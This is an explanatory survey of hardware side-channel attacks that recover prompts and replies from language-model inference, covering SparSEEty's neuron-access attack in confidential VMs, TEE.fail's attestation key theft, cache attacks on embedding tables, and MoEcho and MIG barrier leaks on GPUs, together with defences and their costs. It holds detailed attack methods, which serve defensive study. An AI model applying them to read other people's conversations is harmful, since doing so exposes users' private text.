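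The attack combines three of the signals in the table. Disk requests and page allocations show where the model's weights are in memory. Page accesses during inference then show which neurons the program uses, so the host doesn't need to measure the cache.

Each neuron is either active or inactive, so 15 neurons can produce 2^15 = 32,768 patterns, just enough to give each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary its own. In practice some tokens share a pattern, so the attacker uses the public model to rank the possible next tokens by how well they fit the text recovered so far, then accepts the first one whose pattern matches the observed one.

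Jo and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short token sequences two texts share and equals 1 for a perfect match. Watching 100 neurons in the first layer gave scores above 0.95 for prompts and replies, across all five models and five datasets. Most models needed only about 30 neurons, but OPT-6.7b, whose neurons are active least often, needed at least 80.

The choice of neurons mattered greatly. Jo and colleagues picked those that best distinguish between tokens. With 100 random neurons instead, the score for OPT-6.7b stayed below 0.1.

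Watching 15 to 100 neurons slowed inference by 3.7 to 7.2 percent, depending on the model. Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed it by 33 to 114 percent, which a customer would be much more likely to notice.

When the attacker watches too few neurons, the method can get details wrong. With 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", and with 30 in another model, "November" became "September". Because the method tries likely words first, a wrong guess still reads naturally, and an attacker couldn't tell from the text alone that the date was wrong.

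The attack doesn't apply to every model in a CVM, because this leak exists only when the program takes a shortcut such as discarding some activations. Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b have few neurons that output exactly zero, so the researchers made the program discard the weaker half of the activations in each layer.

#### Private adapters and partial use of a GPU

Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Jo and colleagues found that keeping these extra weights secret did not protect the text. With 200 watched neurons, four of the five models still gave BLEU scores of at least 0.9845. OPT-6.7b reached 0.9103 with 400.

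The results suggest that fine-tuning leaves the first layer's activity largely intact. But the adapters were small and trained for only two passes over a dataset of news headlines, so heavier fine-tuning might alter it more.

In another test, the most active half of the neurons were assumed to run on a GPU, where the host could not observe them. The attack still achieved a perfect score on three models with 50 watched neurons. With 400, it scored 0.9040 on Nemotron-3-8B but failed on OPT-6.7b, scoring 0.0296.

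In OPT-6.7b, the neurons that best distinguish tokens are also the most active ones, so they had been moved to the GPU. A company couldn't count on this accidental protection for another model. A serving program could deliberately keep the most revealing neurons on the GPU, but Jo and colleagues did not test that.

#### Possible defences

The simplest defence is to stop skipping neurons, but this gives up a speedup of up to twofold. Another is to run the whole model on a GPU. Jo and colleagues object that CPUs can be more efficient when fewer than a tenth of a model's neurons are active, which is why many serving programs send this work to the CPU.

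An option with lower overhead is to shuffle the weights within the model file and encrypt the file, which hides from the host which page belongs to which neuron. Encrypting the disk alone is not enough, because it leaves the order of the blocks unchanged. As with tokenizer tables, an attacker who can send prompts can learn the new layout if the weights are shuffled only once. Jo and colleagues think continual reshuffling with oblivious RAM (ORAM) is more principled but has higher overhead.

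Keeping the base model secret might also help, since the attack relies on its weights. But an attacker may be able to identify a public model from its behaviour and download a copy.

### Physical access breaks attestation

TDXRay and SparSEEty need only software, whereas the TEE.fail attack needs physical access to the server. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment used to observe a DDR5 memory bus cost less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for comparable equipment was about $170,000.

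Researchers extracted a key that underpins attestation from Intel machines, even though Intel's system rated those machines as fully trusted and up to date. With this key, they could produce valid-looking attestation reports for software running without any TEE. Customers who relied on such a report would send their prompts to a machine whose operator could read everything.

NVIDIA's GPU attestation did not stop Chuang and colleagues from presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own and running GPU workloads without protection. Services that check both the CPU and the GPU don't necessarily check that they are in the same machine. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, collects independent evidence from each.

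Researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5, even though it ran a constant-time program, written so that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret. Ciphertext hiding didn't help because the researchers read the encrypted data from the memory bus. An oblivious tokenizer hides which addresses the program uses, but it may not protect against someone who can also see when encrypted values repeat.

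Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption in current processors with a microcode update. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a known, physically secure data centre, so in effect their users have to trust the data centre again.

### What the vendors promise

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude some of these attacks from what their products are meant to prevent.

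| Vendor | Excluded from the threat model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Microarchitectural side channels; attacks with physical probes | Software should avoid accesses that depend on secrets |
| AMD | Monitoring of page accesses by the hypervisor; physical attacks | Same advice on software; no fix planned for physical attacks |
| NVIDIA | "Sophisticated" physical attacks; denial of service | |

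In its announcement on TDXRay, Intel called observation of shared caches and timing "architecturally permitted". In its bulletin on TDXRay (2026), AMD classed all the techniques as known, documented and out of scope, and said the paper revealed no new vulnerabilities in AMD products. Hornetz and colleagues had tested only Intel's processors.

In response to TEE.fail, Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks with physical probes are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations.

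NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and aims to prevent probes on the PCIe and DDR memory buses from leaking data or code. But he writes that the CPU vendors' features protect the CVM's data in main memory, and those vendors treat such probes as out of scope. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper could therefore expect more protection than the whole system provides.

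The advice from Intel and AMD is technically sound, since a program whose memory accesses don't depend on the text would have defeated both TDXRay and SparSEEty. Cryptographers have written such programs for years. But language-model software such as llama.cpp was written for speed, and most customers who rent a CVM didn't write it and couldn't easily change it. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and the companies that build these services, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

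### What the protection costs

TEEs slow inference only slightly in most configurations. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel servers, with hardware that Intel provided. On a single processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7 percent compared with running directly on the machine, and by 3.0 to 7.0 percent compared with an ordinary virtual machine. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, so the second comparison is closer to the slowdown they would see from adding TDX.

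TDX's overhead rose to 12 to 24 percent when a model was spread over two processors, partly because the hardware has to encrypt data that travels between them, and partly because instructions about where to place data in memory had no effect under TDX. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors and generated text more slowly than people typically read.

On an H100, confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. The loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches, because the GPU then spent more of its time on arithmetic and less on encrypted transfers.

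NVIDIA has more recently reported better results, with confidential inference running at up to 98 percent of normal speed in benchmarks that cover its Blackwell GPUs. This is a vendor's best case, and typical losses may be larger. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA also promises nearly normal speed across a rack of its newer Rubin GPUs.

Price may matter more than speed when customers choose between confidential CPUs and GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as CPUs with TDX when a small model served few requests at a time. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. Customers with small models and little traffic therefore have a reason to choose the CPU-only setup that Jo and colleagues attacked.

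### What a curious operator can no longer do

Most people with access to a cloud server are unlikely to mount attacks like these. An administrator might look through a customer's memory out of curiosity, or an intruder might copy it after breaking into the host. Either could find readable prompts on an ordinary server, but with a TEE they get encrypted data or zeros. They also can't quietly replace the serving program with one that logs conversations, if the customer checks the attestation report and the attestation keys are still secret.

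To carry out the remaining software attacks, the operator has to modify the host's system software and record the CVM's activity while it processes the prompt. An operator who wasn't recording at the time can't use these attacks to recover the conversation later. With an ordinary server, an old memory snapshot might be enough to recover it.

Recording also leaves traces that the customer could look for. Hornetz and colleagues suggest running a monitor inside the CVM that raises an alarm when page faults or cache misses are unusually frequent. SparSEEty would be harder to catch this way because Jo and colleagues designed it to cause few page faults. For Gemma-7b, watching 100 selected neurons caused about 82 faults per token, while watching the whole first layer caused more than 12,000.

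## What can processor and operating-system isolation block?

Processors and operating systems already offer settings that stop most of the cache attacks described so far, but each setting stops only one kind of attack. An administrator who chooses the wrong one can take on its full overhead without gaining any protection. For example, both 2025 papers on embedding tables recommend Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), which divides a processor's last-level cache between programs, but it probably wouldn't have stopped either paper's attack.

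The table shows what each control does on its own. Gao and colleagues used Flush+Reload on model data, as did Adiletta and Sunar. Weiss and colleagues used Prime+Probe on the L1 cache, and Xu and colleagues used it on a cache shared by the whole chip.

| Control | Flush+Reload on model data | Prime+Probe on L1 through SMT | Prime+Probe on a shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared copy of the model | Blocks | Leaves | Leaves |
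| SMT off, or only trusted threads paired | Leaves | Blocks | Leaves |
| Page colouring | Leaves, if pages stay shared | Leaves | Blocks |
| Intel CAT | Leaves, if pages stay shared | Leaves | Mostly blocks |
| Dedicated cores | Leaves, if pages stay shared | Blocks | Leaves |
| Dedicated host | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

These controls protect against another program or another tenant. They offer little against a hostile host, because the host's own system software applies them.

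### Ending shared copies of the model

Flush+Reload works only if the attacker and victim share a memory page, so the most direct defence is to give each program its own copy of the model. Gao and colleagues tested this in llama.cpp by turning off memory mapping. The model took 17 percent longer to load, and two or more instances serving different users needed nearly 32 percent more memory. The delay occurs only at start-up, so it matters little on a server that runs for weeks. The extra memory stays in use as long as the instances run, but a laptop owner who runs a single instance has no second copy to store.

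Page deduplication can undo this defence. After Linux merges two identical pages, a program gets its own copy again only if it writes to the page. A model's weights don't change during inference, so merged pages would stay merged. An attacker could download the same public model, load it privately and wait for the operating system to merge the two copies. Gao and colleagues list deduplication as the fallback for an attacker who can't map the victim's file.

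Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues (2018) wrote in *DAWG* that cloud operators typically disabled page sharing between virtual machines because of cache attacks. Operators therefore seem to have accepted long ago the performance loss that makes Adiletta and Sunar hesitate to turn off deduplication.

Weiss and colleagues used shared code in the tokenizer library to time their measurements. A private copy of the library would remove that shared code, whereas private copies of the model don't stop the attack. A private copy of the library should take far less memory than one of the model, but nobody has tested how much it would weaken the attack.

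### Restricting who may map the model file

Gao and colleagues prefer to keep memory mapping but limit it to designated programs. The operating system would check each program, for example through small routines inside the Linux kernel, before letting it share the model's pages. Trusted instances could then keep sharing one copy in memory. Gao and colleagues didn't build or measure such a system, and they write that current programs for running local models lack one.

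Ordinary file permissions offer partial protection. A server administrator can run the model under its own user account and make the file unreadable to every other account. This often fails on a personal computer, because a malicious app usually runs under the same account as the model. The operating system would have to restrict access by program as well as by user. In both cases, deduplication also has to be off, since the attacker may have a copy of the file from elsewhere.

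### Turning off SMT, or pairing only trusted threads

Turning off SMT removes the sibling thread that Weiss and colleagues' attack needs. Unless the operating system flushes the L1 cache at each switch, a program that takes turns with the victim on one core could still inspect what the victim left there. Other work would probably have overwritten much of that trace by the time the program ran.

Weiss and colleagues state that disabling SMT reduces performance by 25 to 35 percent, citing TechSpot (2019), which tested two Intel desktop chips, the six-core i7-8700K and the four-core i7-7700K. The losses in applications ranged from 24 percent in a rendering benchmark to 39 percent in file compression. The effect on games varied much more. The four-core chip lost 37 percent of its average frame rate in one game, while another game ran slightly faster without SMT.

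The range is a poor guide to how much performance a user of a local model would lose, because TechSpot didn't test a language model, and Weiss and colleagues cite the range without measuring inference themselves. The loss is probably small if the model runs on a graphics card, since the six-core chip lost little in games where the graphics card was the bottleneck. If the model runs on the CPU, the loss might also be below 25 percent, because decode spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and a second thread per core can't make the memory faster. An owner can check by timing the same model with SMT on and off.

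Core scheduling is a lower-overhead alternative that leaves SMT on but only lets threads share a core if they trust each other. In a cloud, both threads of a core then belong to the same virtual machine. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating-system design, assumes either this arrangement or no SMT, and notes that hypervisor providers advise against sharing cores between virtual machines. Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* says that Azure, the company's cloud, already uses core scheduling. Another Azure tenant therefore shouldn't be able to run on the same core as a victim's detokenizer at the same time.

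Core scheduling between virtual machines doesn't separate programs inside the same virtual machine. A company that runs an untrusted plug-in in the same virtual machine as its model has to isolate the two itself. On a desktop, the scheduler would need to treat the plug-in and the model as mutually untrusted, even though both belong to the same user.

### Page colouring

The physical address of a piece of data determines which set of a shared cache it can use. An operating system can therefore divide the cache by choosing pages for each program whose lines never fall in the same sets. Pages that cover the same sets have the same colour. In a simple cache, the number of available colours is

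(number of sets × line size) / page size.

A cache with 2,048 sets and 64-byte lines has 2,048 × 64 / 4,096 = 32 colours if pages are 4 KB. With 2 MB pages, each page covers every set 16 times, so the operating system has no colours to choose from.

Weiss and colleagues mention page colouring among the defences that can reduce the signal, but it can't divide the L1 caches they attacked. Those caches have 64 sets, so with 64-byte lines and 4,096-byte pages there is only one colour (64 × 64 / 4,096 = 1), and every page covers the whole cache. Page colouring could help against Prime+Probe attacks on larger caches, such as Xu and colleagues' attack on Apple's M1, if the operating system also coloured the pages that the GPU uses.

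Colouring alone doesn't stop Flush+Reload either. Two programs that map the same page use the same cache lines, whatever the page's colour.

Page colouring also ties cache space to memory. As Kiriansky and colleagues explain, a program that gets one eighth of the cache must also get its pages from one eighth of the physical memory. A 40 GB model on a machine with 64 GB would therefore have to be given five eighths of the cache, even if it didn't benefit from that much. Cloud providers also rely on 2 MB pages, and returning to 4 KB pages would slow virtual machines. Linux didn't support page colouring when Kiriansky and colleagues wrote in 2018, and Weiss and colleagues say cache partitioning is generally not enabled on consumer systems.

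### Why CAT doesn't stop Flush+Reload

CAT divides the cache by ways instead of sets. Intel's *Introduction to Cache Allocation Technology* explains that each class of programs has a bitmask controlling how much of the cache it can allocate. On a processor with a 20-bit mask, each bit stands for 5 percent of the cache, so four masks of five bits each divide it into quarters. Intel designed CAT to improve performance by keeping one busy program from crowding out the others.

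Gao and colleagues write that CAT can eliminate both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe on the last-level cache. Adiletta and Sunar also recommend CAT, reasoning that it would stop the attacker learning anything useful from evictions and timing. This is largely right for Prime+Probe. Intel's *Usage Models for Cache Allocation Technology* confirms that programs with non-overlapping masks don't compete for space in the last-level cache. The victim's reads then no longer evict the attacker's data, so Prime+Probe can't detect them.

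Flush+Reload doesn't depend on competition for cache space. A CAT mask limits where the processor may place a line after a miss, but not which lines a program may hit. The Linux kernel document *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* explains that a program can still read and write data outside its allocated area if that data is already in the cache. Chatre's Intel slides, *Introducing Cache Pseudo Locking to Reduce Memory Access Latency*, likewise show that the processor serves hits from the entire cache.

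Suppose CAT lets the model fill only the left half of the cache and the attack program only the right half, and both have mapped the same model file. The attacker flushes a line from row 9,259 of the embedding table, the row for "Hello". This works even if the line is in the left half, because CAT's masks don't restrict flush instructions. When the user's prompt contains "Hello", the model reads the row and the processor puts the line back in the left half. The attacker's next read finds it there and returns quickly, as it would without CAT.

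Kiriansky and colleagues described this weakness in 2018. Neither of the 2025 papers reports testing CAT. Gao and colleagues compared three Intel desktop chips and note that consumer chips typically don't offer CAT for the last-level cache.

Ending page sharing stops Flush+Reload with or without CAT. CAT is still useful afterwards against Prime+Probe, though its separation isn't complete:

- A cache keeps a record of recent use in each set to decide which line to discard next. Under CAT, all partitions share that record. Kiriansky and colleagues show how one program's reads can thereby change which of another program's lines the processor discards.
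- According to the Linux kernel documentation, moving a program to a smaller partition doesn't evict its old lines, so the program may go on using them in the old partition.
- Intel warns in its developer manual that power-saving features which shrink or switch off caches take precedence over the masks.

CAT wouldn't have helped against Weiss and colleagues' attack, because dividing the last-level cache leaves L1 shared. CAT therefore blocks none of the three attacks on text described for ordinary Intel machines, although researchers recommend it more readily than any other hardware feature.

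### A partition that also hides hits

DAWG, designed by Kiriansky and colleagues, fixes CAT's main weakness. Each group of programs, or protection domain, gets its own cache ways, and the processor ignores matching lines in other domains' ways. Flush instructions affect only the domain that issues them. Each domain also has its own part of the record used to choose which line to discard.

If two domains read the same page, the cache holds a separate copy of the line for each domain. In the "Hello" example, the attacker would flush and reload only its own copy, so it would learn nothing from the delay. The two programs could still share one copy of the model in main memory, so DAWG would avoid the extra memory use that Gao and colleagues measured. DAWG could also block Prime+Probe in L1, because designers can apply the same method there and give each SMT thread its own domain.

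DAWG requires small changes to the processor. Each cache needs up to 256 bits of extra state to describe the partitions, and every hit passes through one more logic gate. Kiriansky and colleagues estimated the slowdown by simulating an eight-core processor. When programs had half of the last-level cache, even the more memory-intensive programs in one standard set slowed by at most 2 percent, but some programs that analyse large graphs slowed by up to 15 percent. With only a quarter of the L2 cache and an eighth of the last-level cache, most programs in the standard set slowed by 4 to 7 percent, and one slowed by 12 percent.

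None of these programs was a language model. Another experiment is more relevant because it measured the effect of preventing programs from sharing read-only data in the cache. On a real Intel processor, the graph programs ran nearly as fast with private data as with shared data. Kiriansky and colleagues attribute this partly to the programs reading that data in long sequential streams. Inference on a CPU reads the weights in a similar way, so the slowdown for a language model might also be small.

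Partitioning a cache by ways limits how many tenants can share a processor. If the last-level cache must also hold everything in the smaller caches, DAWG can support only as many active domains as that cache has ways, such as 16 or 20.

DAWG was a research proposal. The Linux kernel documentation still describes CAT as letting a program hit cached data outside its partition, so Intel hasn't added the restriction on hits that would stop Flush+Reload.

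### Dedicated cores

A tenant who doesn't share a core with anyone has private L1 caches and usually private L2 caches. Public clouds increasingly sell virtual machines with a fixed share of the hardware, including cores of their own, because this makes performance predictable. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves also let a customer's virtual machine give some of its cores to an isolated enclave, but the customer still has to trust Amazon's hypervisor to keep those cores separate.

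Castes and Baumann (2024), in *Sharing is leaking*, designed a version that doesn't require this trust. In their core-gapped confidential virtual machines, attested firmware runs each virtual processor on only one physical core. No untrusted code runs on that core from the virtual machine's first instruction to its last. When the virtual machine needs the hypervisor, the firmware sends a request to another core instead of letting the hypervisor take over the current one.

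Castes and Baumann list more than 30 vulnerabilities published since 2018 that broke isolation on mainstream processors. Only one leaked between cores seriously enough for the vendor to issue an advisory and for cloud providers to respond. The separate cores in this design would therefore have protected customers from nearly all of these vulnerabilities, even before they were discovered.

Castes and Baumann built a prototype for Arm processors. The hardware it needs wasn't available, so they measured its speed on an ordinary Arm server against a virtual machine without confidential protection. Both setups used the same number of physical cores, so the core-gapped virtual machine lost one core to the host.

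| Workload | Core-gapped machine compared with an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Processor-heavy benchmark | Competitive, and sometimes slightly faster |
| Redis database, simple requests | About 10% more requests per second, but the slowest 1% took up to 20% longer |
| Network with direct access to the card | Delay within 10–20 microseconds, up to 5% more throughput |
| Network emulated by the host | 30–70% less throughput, up to twice the delay |

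Early versions were slow because timer interrupts repeatedly triggered calls to the host. Handling the interrupts in firmware cut these calls from 37,712 to 1,324 in one benchmark. A model running on CPUs spends most of its time computing and sends little data over the network, so its results would probably resemble those in the first row.

Core gapping wouldn't stop every attack on protected language models. Castes and Baumann exclude the last-level cache and recommend partitioning it separately. The host would still manage the virtual machine's memory and disk and receive its page faults, so SparSEEty would probably still work. TDXRay would require the host to measure the cache from another core. Tenants on separate cores also mustn't share pages, since Gao and colleagues note that Flush+Reload works even between processors in different sockets of one machine.

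Intel's processors could probably support core gapping with a change to the TDX module. But the processor loads only modules that Intel has signed, so outside researchers can't add the feature, even though Intel has published the module's source code. AMD's design has no trusted software on the processor above the hypervisor, and Castes and Baumann expect core gapping to require changes to the processor itself.

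### Dividing everything that tenants share

Besides cores and caches, programs share the directories that record which core holds which cache line and the main-memory banks that keep recently used rows ready, and both can leak information. *On the Effectiveness of Intel’s CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology* (Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee, 2024) reports that the researchers who first attacked these directories suggested partitioning them with something similar to CAT.

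*Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* (2024) describes Marghera, a system in which Microsoft researchers tried to divide all of these parts at once. Marghera starts from a description of how a particular processor shares its caches, directories and memory banks between threads. The hypervisor uses this description to assign threads and memory pages so that no two tenants share any of the parts listed. It divides only what tenants would otherwise share, because splitting a cache that already belongs to one tenant would reduce speed without improving isolation.

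The team implemented this for the AMD EPYC 7543P, a server processor made of several chiplets, or separate pieces of silicon. Microsoft reports an overhead below 2 percent when each tenant gets whole chiplets and its own memory channels. When tenants get whole chiplets but share the channels, the hypervisor has to colour memory, and the overhead rises to at most 4 percent. This version works with 2 MB pages because the processor also uses address bits above the 2 MB boundary to choose where data goes. It therefore avoids one of the main objections to older forms of page colouring.

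These are among the lowest overheads reported for any broad isolation scheme, but they come from general cloud benchmarks, not language models. The smallest unit that can be assigned is a whole chiplet, which would be wasteful for a tenant who needs only one or two cores. Customers also have to trust the hypervisor, because it assigns the chiplets.

The hardest part is knowing what to divide. AMD doesn't publish the functions that map addresses to caches and banks, so the researchers had to work them out by experiment. If they missed a shared part, tenants' data could still leak through it. Microsoft acknowledges that this approach is incomplete and doesn't scale to the many kinds of processor in a cloud. It calls the system a research prototype and says it is working with processor vendors on future chips that would report their own sharing rules. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko,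 Solt and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tests the boundaries between virtual machines and between privilege levels for leaks, because current software defences are mostly patches written after each new attack.

A cloud customer who doesn't want to rely on any of this can rent a whole server, known as a dedicated host. This blocks every cache attack that depends on sharing the server with another tenant. The customer pays for the entire machine, which is wasteful for a small model but may cost little extra for a large one that fills the server anyway. A dedicated host doesn't protect against the cloud operator or other users of the same model service, who can still time its replies.

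### What personal computers support

Most of the stronger controls exist only on servers. Intel offers CAT mainly on its Xeon processors, and a laptop has no hypervisor that assigns chiplets to tenants. A laptop owner can still turn off memory mapping and page deduplication, and can often turn off SMT in the firmware settings. Together, these changes stop the embedding and detokenizer attacks, but they make loading somewhat slower and reduce inference speed by an unknown amount.

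Some newer machines need only the first two changes. According to Digital Trends, Intel's Arrow Lake and Lunar Lake chips have no SMT, so an attacker has no sibling thread to run on. Weiss and colleagues' attack still worked on Intel's 13th-generation laptop chip, which does have SMT.

None of these settings would stop the attack by Xu and colleagues on an Apple M1. Partitioning the chip's shared cache might, but Apple would have to implement it.

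## How well are users separated on GPUs and other accelerators?

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share its internal hardware with other customers. But GPUs are expensive and a small model leaves much of one idle, so providers also let several customers share a GPU. Attackers on a shared GPU have mostly learned which model another customer was running and how long its replies were, not the text itself. Mixture-of-experts models are the main exception, because the text determines which parts of the model run.

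### What tenants share on a GPU

A GPU contains many small processors, each with its own L1 cache. They share an L2 cache (50 MB on NVIDIA's H100), the GPU's memory and a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations from programs' virtual addresses to physical ones. Programs also share the PCIe link to the CPU and, in larger servers, the NVLink connections between GPUs.

Most of these parts can leak. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *INVALIDATE+COMPARE*, built a cache attack for recent NVIDIA GPUs that doesn't need a timer. *NVBleed* (2025) describes leaks through NVLink, which arise partly because ordinary users can read NVIDIA's counters of NVLink traffic.

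By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns, each using the whole GPU for a short time slice. The length of a slice depends on how much work its program has. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, used a program that did almost no work to measure how long another program kept the GPU busy. They could identify which of 20 image-recognition models the other program was training, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 94.4 percent. The score fell to about 50 percent in the worst case, when the amount of other activity on the GPU differed greatly between profiling and attack. They did not try to recover text from a language model.

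NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. It advised privacy-sensitive users to use confidential computing or Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU. MIG divides a server GPU into up to seven instances, which run at the same time on separate hardware. This blocks the attack by Kim and colleagues unless the attacker can start a program inside the victim's instance.

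| Part of the GPU | With time-slicing | With MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units | Whole GPU, in turns | Separate |
| L2 cache | Shared | Separate, but some side effects cross over |
| TLB | Shared | Shared on the A100's generation; NVIDIA says it has closed the leak on the H100's |
| Memory controllers and channels | Shared | Separate |
| PCIe link to the CPU | Shared | Shared |
| Power supply | Shared | Shared |

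The shared PCIe link can leak information between users even with MIG. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) reports leaks between MIG instances through parts of the GPU outside its compute cores. In one attack, a program in another instance read the traffic on the PCIe link and identified which language model the victim was running.

### How a choice of experts reveals text

MoEcho, an attack by Ding and colleagues, reveals which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. During prefill, the inference program groups the prompt tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. An expert with more tokens takes longer on a CPU and occupies more threads on a GPU, so an attacker can learn how many tokens each expert received, but not which ones.

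Decode reveals more because the model processes one token at a time. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 26 layers of experts, and each layer uses 6 of 64 experts for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose those 6, so a single layer has many more possible patterns than the vocabulary has tokens. Similar tokens tend to use similar experts, but the patterns still contain enough information to identify most tokens.

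Ding and colleagues found two ways to observe the experts on CPUs and two on GPUs. On a CPU, they measured how heavily the victim used the core's caches, which shows how long each expert ran, and checked which experts' memory pages it had touched. On a GPU, they counted threads with NVIDIA's performance-monitoring tool and used the TLB to see which experts' memory the victim had used.

The attacker has to meet several conditions:

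- On a CPU, it has to run on the victim's core and share the model library with the victim.
- On a GPU, it also has to share the library, and needs access to the performance monitor for the attack on prompts.
- In both cases, it first has to profile the model with its own prompts.

The third condition is easy to meet for a public model. Recording 10,000 prompts took about an hour, and recording enough replies took 54 to 75 hours per dataset. Access to the performance monitor may be harder to get. Ding and colleagues write that their monitor didn't require administrator rights, but Kim and colleagues report that NVIDIA restricted its performance counters to privileged users after an earlier attack. Access may therefore depend on the tool and how the administrator has configured it.

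The table shows the main results for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. The first column of results uses a direct recording of the experts, without a side channel.

| What the attack inferred | Direct recording | CPU attack | GPU attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness named in a short, form-like prompt | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens of the reply | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

The attack on prompts is weaker than its result suggests, because the attacker chose from a list of 116 illnesses and knew the prompt's template. When the user described the illness freely, accuracy fell to 56.5 percent for short prompts and 68.8 percent for longer ones, even with direct recordings. Both figures are still far above the 0.9 percent expected from guessing, but an attacker couldn't rely on a single answer.

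The attack on replies comes closer to recovering the text. Many of its mistakes preserved the meaning, such as "home mouse" for "house mouse", but others did not, such as 1989 for 1999 in a reply about NVIDIA's history. Accuracy also depended on the topics the attacker had prepared for. An attacker who trained on one dataset and attacked another recovered only 68 to 86 percent of tokens, but training on all three datasets together brought accuracy back above 91 percent.

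A busy server would make the attack harder. When three other users ran the same model, the GPU attack identified 68.3 percent of active experts, down from 94.3 percent, and the CPU attack identified 81.4 percent, down from 99.2 percent. Serving programs also often process several users' requests as one batch, which mixes their expert counts.

#### Defences against MoEcho

Ding and colleagues suggest several defences but didn't test any of them. One is to add noise to the choice of experts during training, which could make the model less accurate. Another is to use more general experts. TinyMixtral, which has only 4 large experts per layer, leaked much less than DeepSeek-V2 Lite, and with free-form prompts the attacker named the right illness less than 10 percent of the time. But TinyMixtral is also much smaller, so the number of experts may not explain the whole difference.

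Another proposed defence is to run the experts in random order. This would make it harder to match running times to experts during prefill, but it probably wouldn't protect replies, because the memory pages and TLB entries still show which experts the program used. Spreading the experts over several devices has a similar weakness, since the traffic between devices may reveal which experts were used.

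Restricting access to performance counters, precise timers and the system call that moves pages out of memory is an easier first step. It removes some of the attacker's tools but leaves the pattern of work across experts unchanged. Making every expert do the same amount of work would remove more of that pattern, but it would also lose much of the saving in computation that mixture-of-experts models are meant to provide.

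### What crosses a MIG boundary

MIG should block MoEcho's GPU channels on an H100, because the attacker and victim no longer share a TLB or a set of compute units. NVIDIA also says that programs in different instances don't interfere with each other in the L2 cache, and its white paper on the H100's confidential mode lists cache side channels as mitigated.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested whether partitioning an H100 keeps its instances separate. The partition itself worked. Ordinary reads and writes in one instance never pushed another instance's data out of the cache, so Prime+Probe had nothing to measure. A program shutting down did empty the L2 cache of the whole GPU, but this happens too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

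The leak came from memory barriers, which make a program wait until its earlier reads and writes have finished, so that later ones don't overtake them. Gu and colleagues found that a barrier in one instance delays certain reads in all the others. The delay was about 11 cycles on a read that takes roughly 1,600, or 0.7 percent, but it was steady enough to detect.

Most programs rarely use barriers directly, but the H100 also issues them each time the CPU starts a kernel, a small GPU program that performs one step of the work, such as a matrix multiplication. One run of the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B started about 19,000 kernels. An attacker in another instance can therefore follow the timing of the victim's computation without special privileges or any data shared with the victim.

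This rhythm differs between models. Gu and colleagues recorded 20 language models, each 300 times with varying prompts, and identified the running model with an average F1 score of 94.3 percent. Prefill and decode also look different, because prefill runs longer kernels and starts them less often. The duration of the decode phase reveals the length of the reply. GPT-Neo took about 0.06 seconds per extra token, and for replies of 30 to 100 tokens the attacker could determine the exact number of tokens 97.4 percent of the time. Prompt length was harder to measure, since prefill processes all the tokens together. The attacker could tell prompts apart with more than 90 percent accuracy only when they differed by about 15 tokens.

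The lengths of a prompt and its reply reveal much less than their words. For example, a long prompt with a short reply suggests that the user asked for a summary, but doesn't reveal its subject. A mixture-of-experts model may leak more than lengths. Gu and colleagues ran 20 prompts of equal length through a small model with 8 experts per layer and told them apart with an F1 score of 99 percent. The attacker had recorded all 20 prompts beforehand, so this shows that the content affects the signal, but not that the attacker could read an unknown prompt.

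The length attack works best when the victim processes one request at a time. If requests are batched, the attacker may see several replies end but can't tell which length belongs to which prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that customers with few requests are the most likely to use MIG, which seems right, because a busy service would probably need the whole GPU. Other tenants' activity adds noise. With two other programs running, the rate at which a deliberate sender could pass data to another instance fell from 1.57 to between 0.77 and 0.93 kilobits per second.

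#### NVIDIA's answer

Gu and colleagues notified NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the finding secret until October. It gave them no details of a fix for the H100's generation. NVIDIA said its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. It didn't claim that this removes the leak, and Gu and colleagues didn't test a Blackwell GPU.

On the older A100 and A30, starting a kernel doesn't trigger a barrier that other instances can detect, so the attacks on language models failed. Two programs could still use barriers to send each other messages on purpose.

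Gu and colleagues also couldn't test MIG together with confidential computing, because NVIDIA hadn't released the driver for that combination. Confidential computing would encrypt the victim's data, but that by itself doesn't change when kernels start, so the leak could well remain unless the new driver handles barriers differently.

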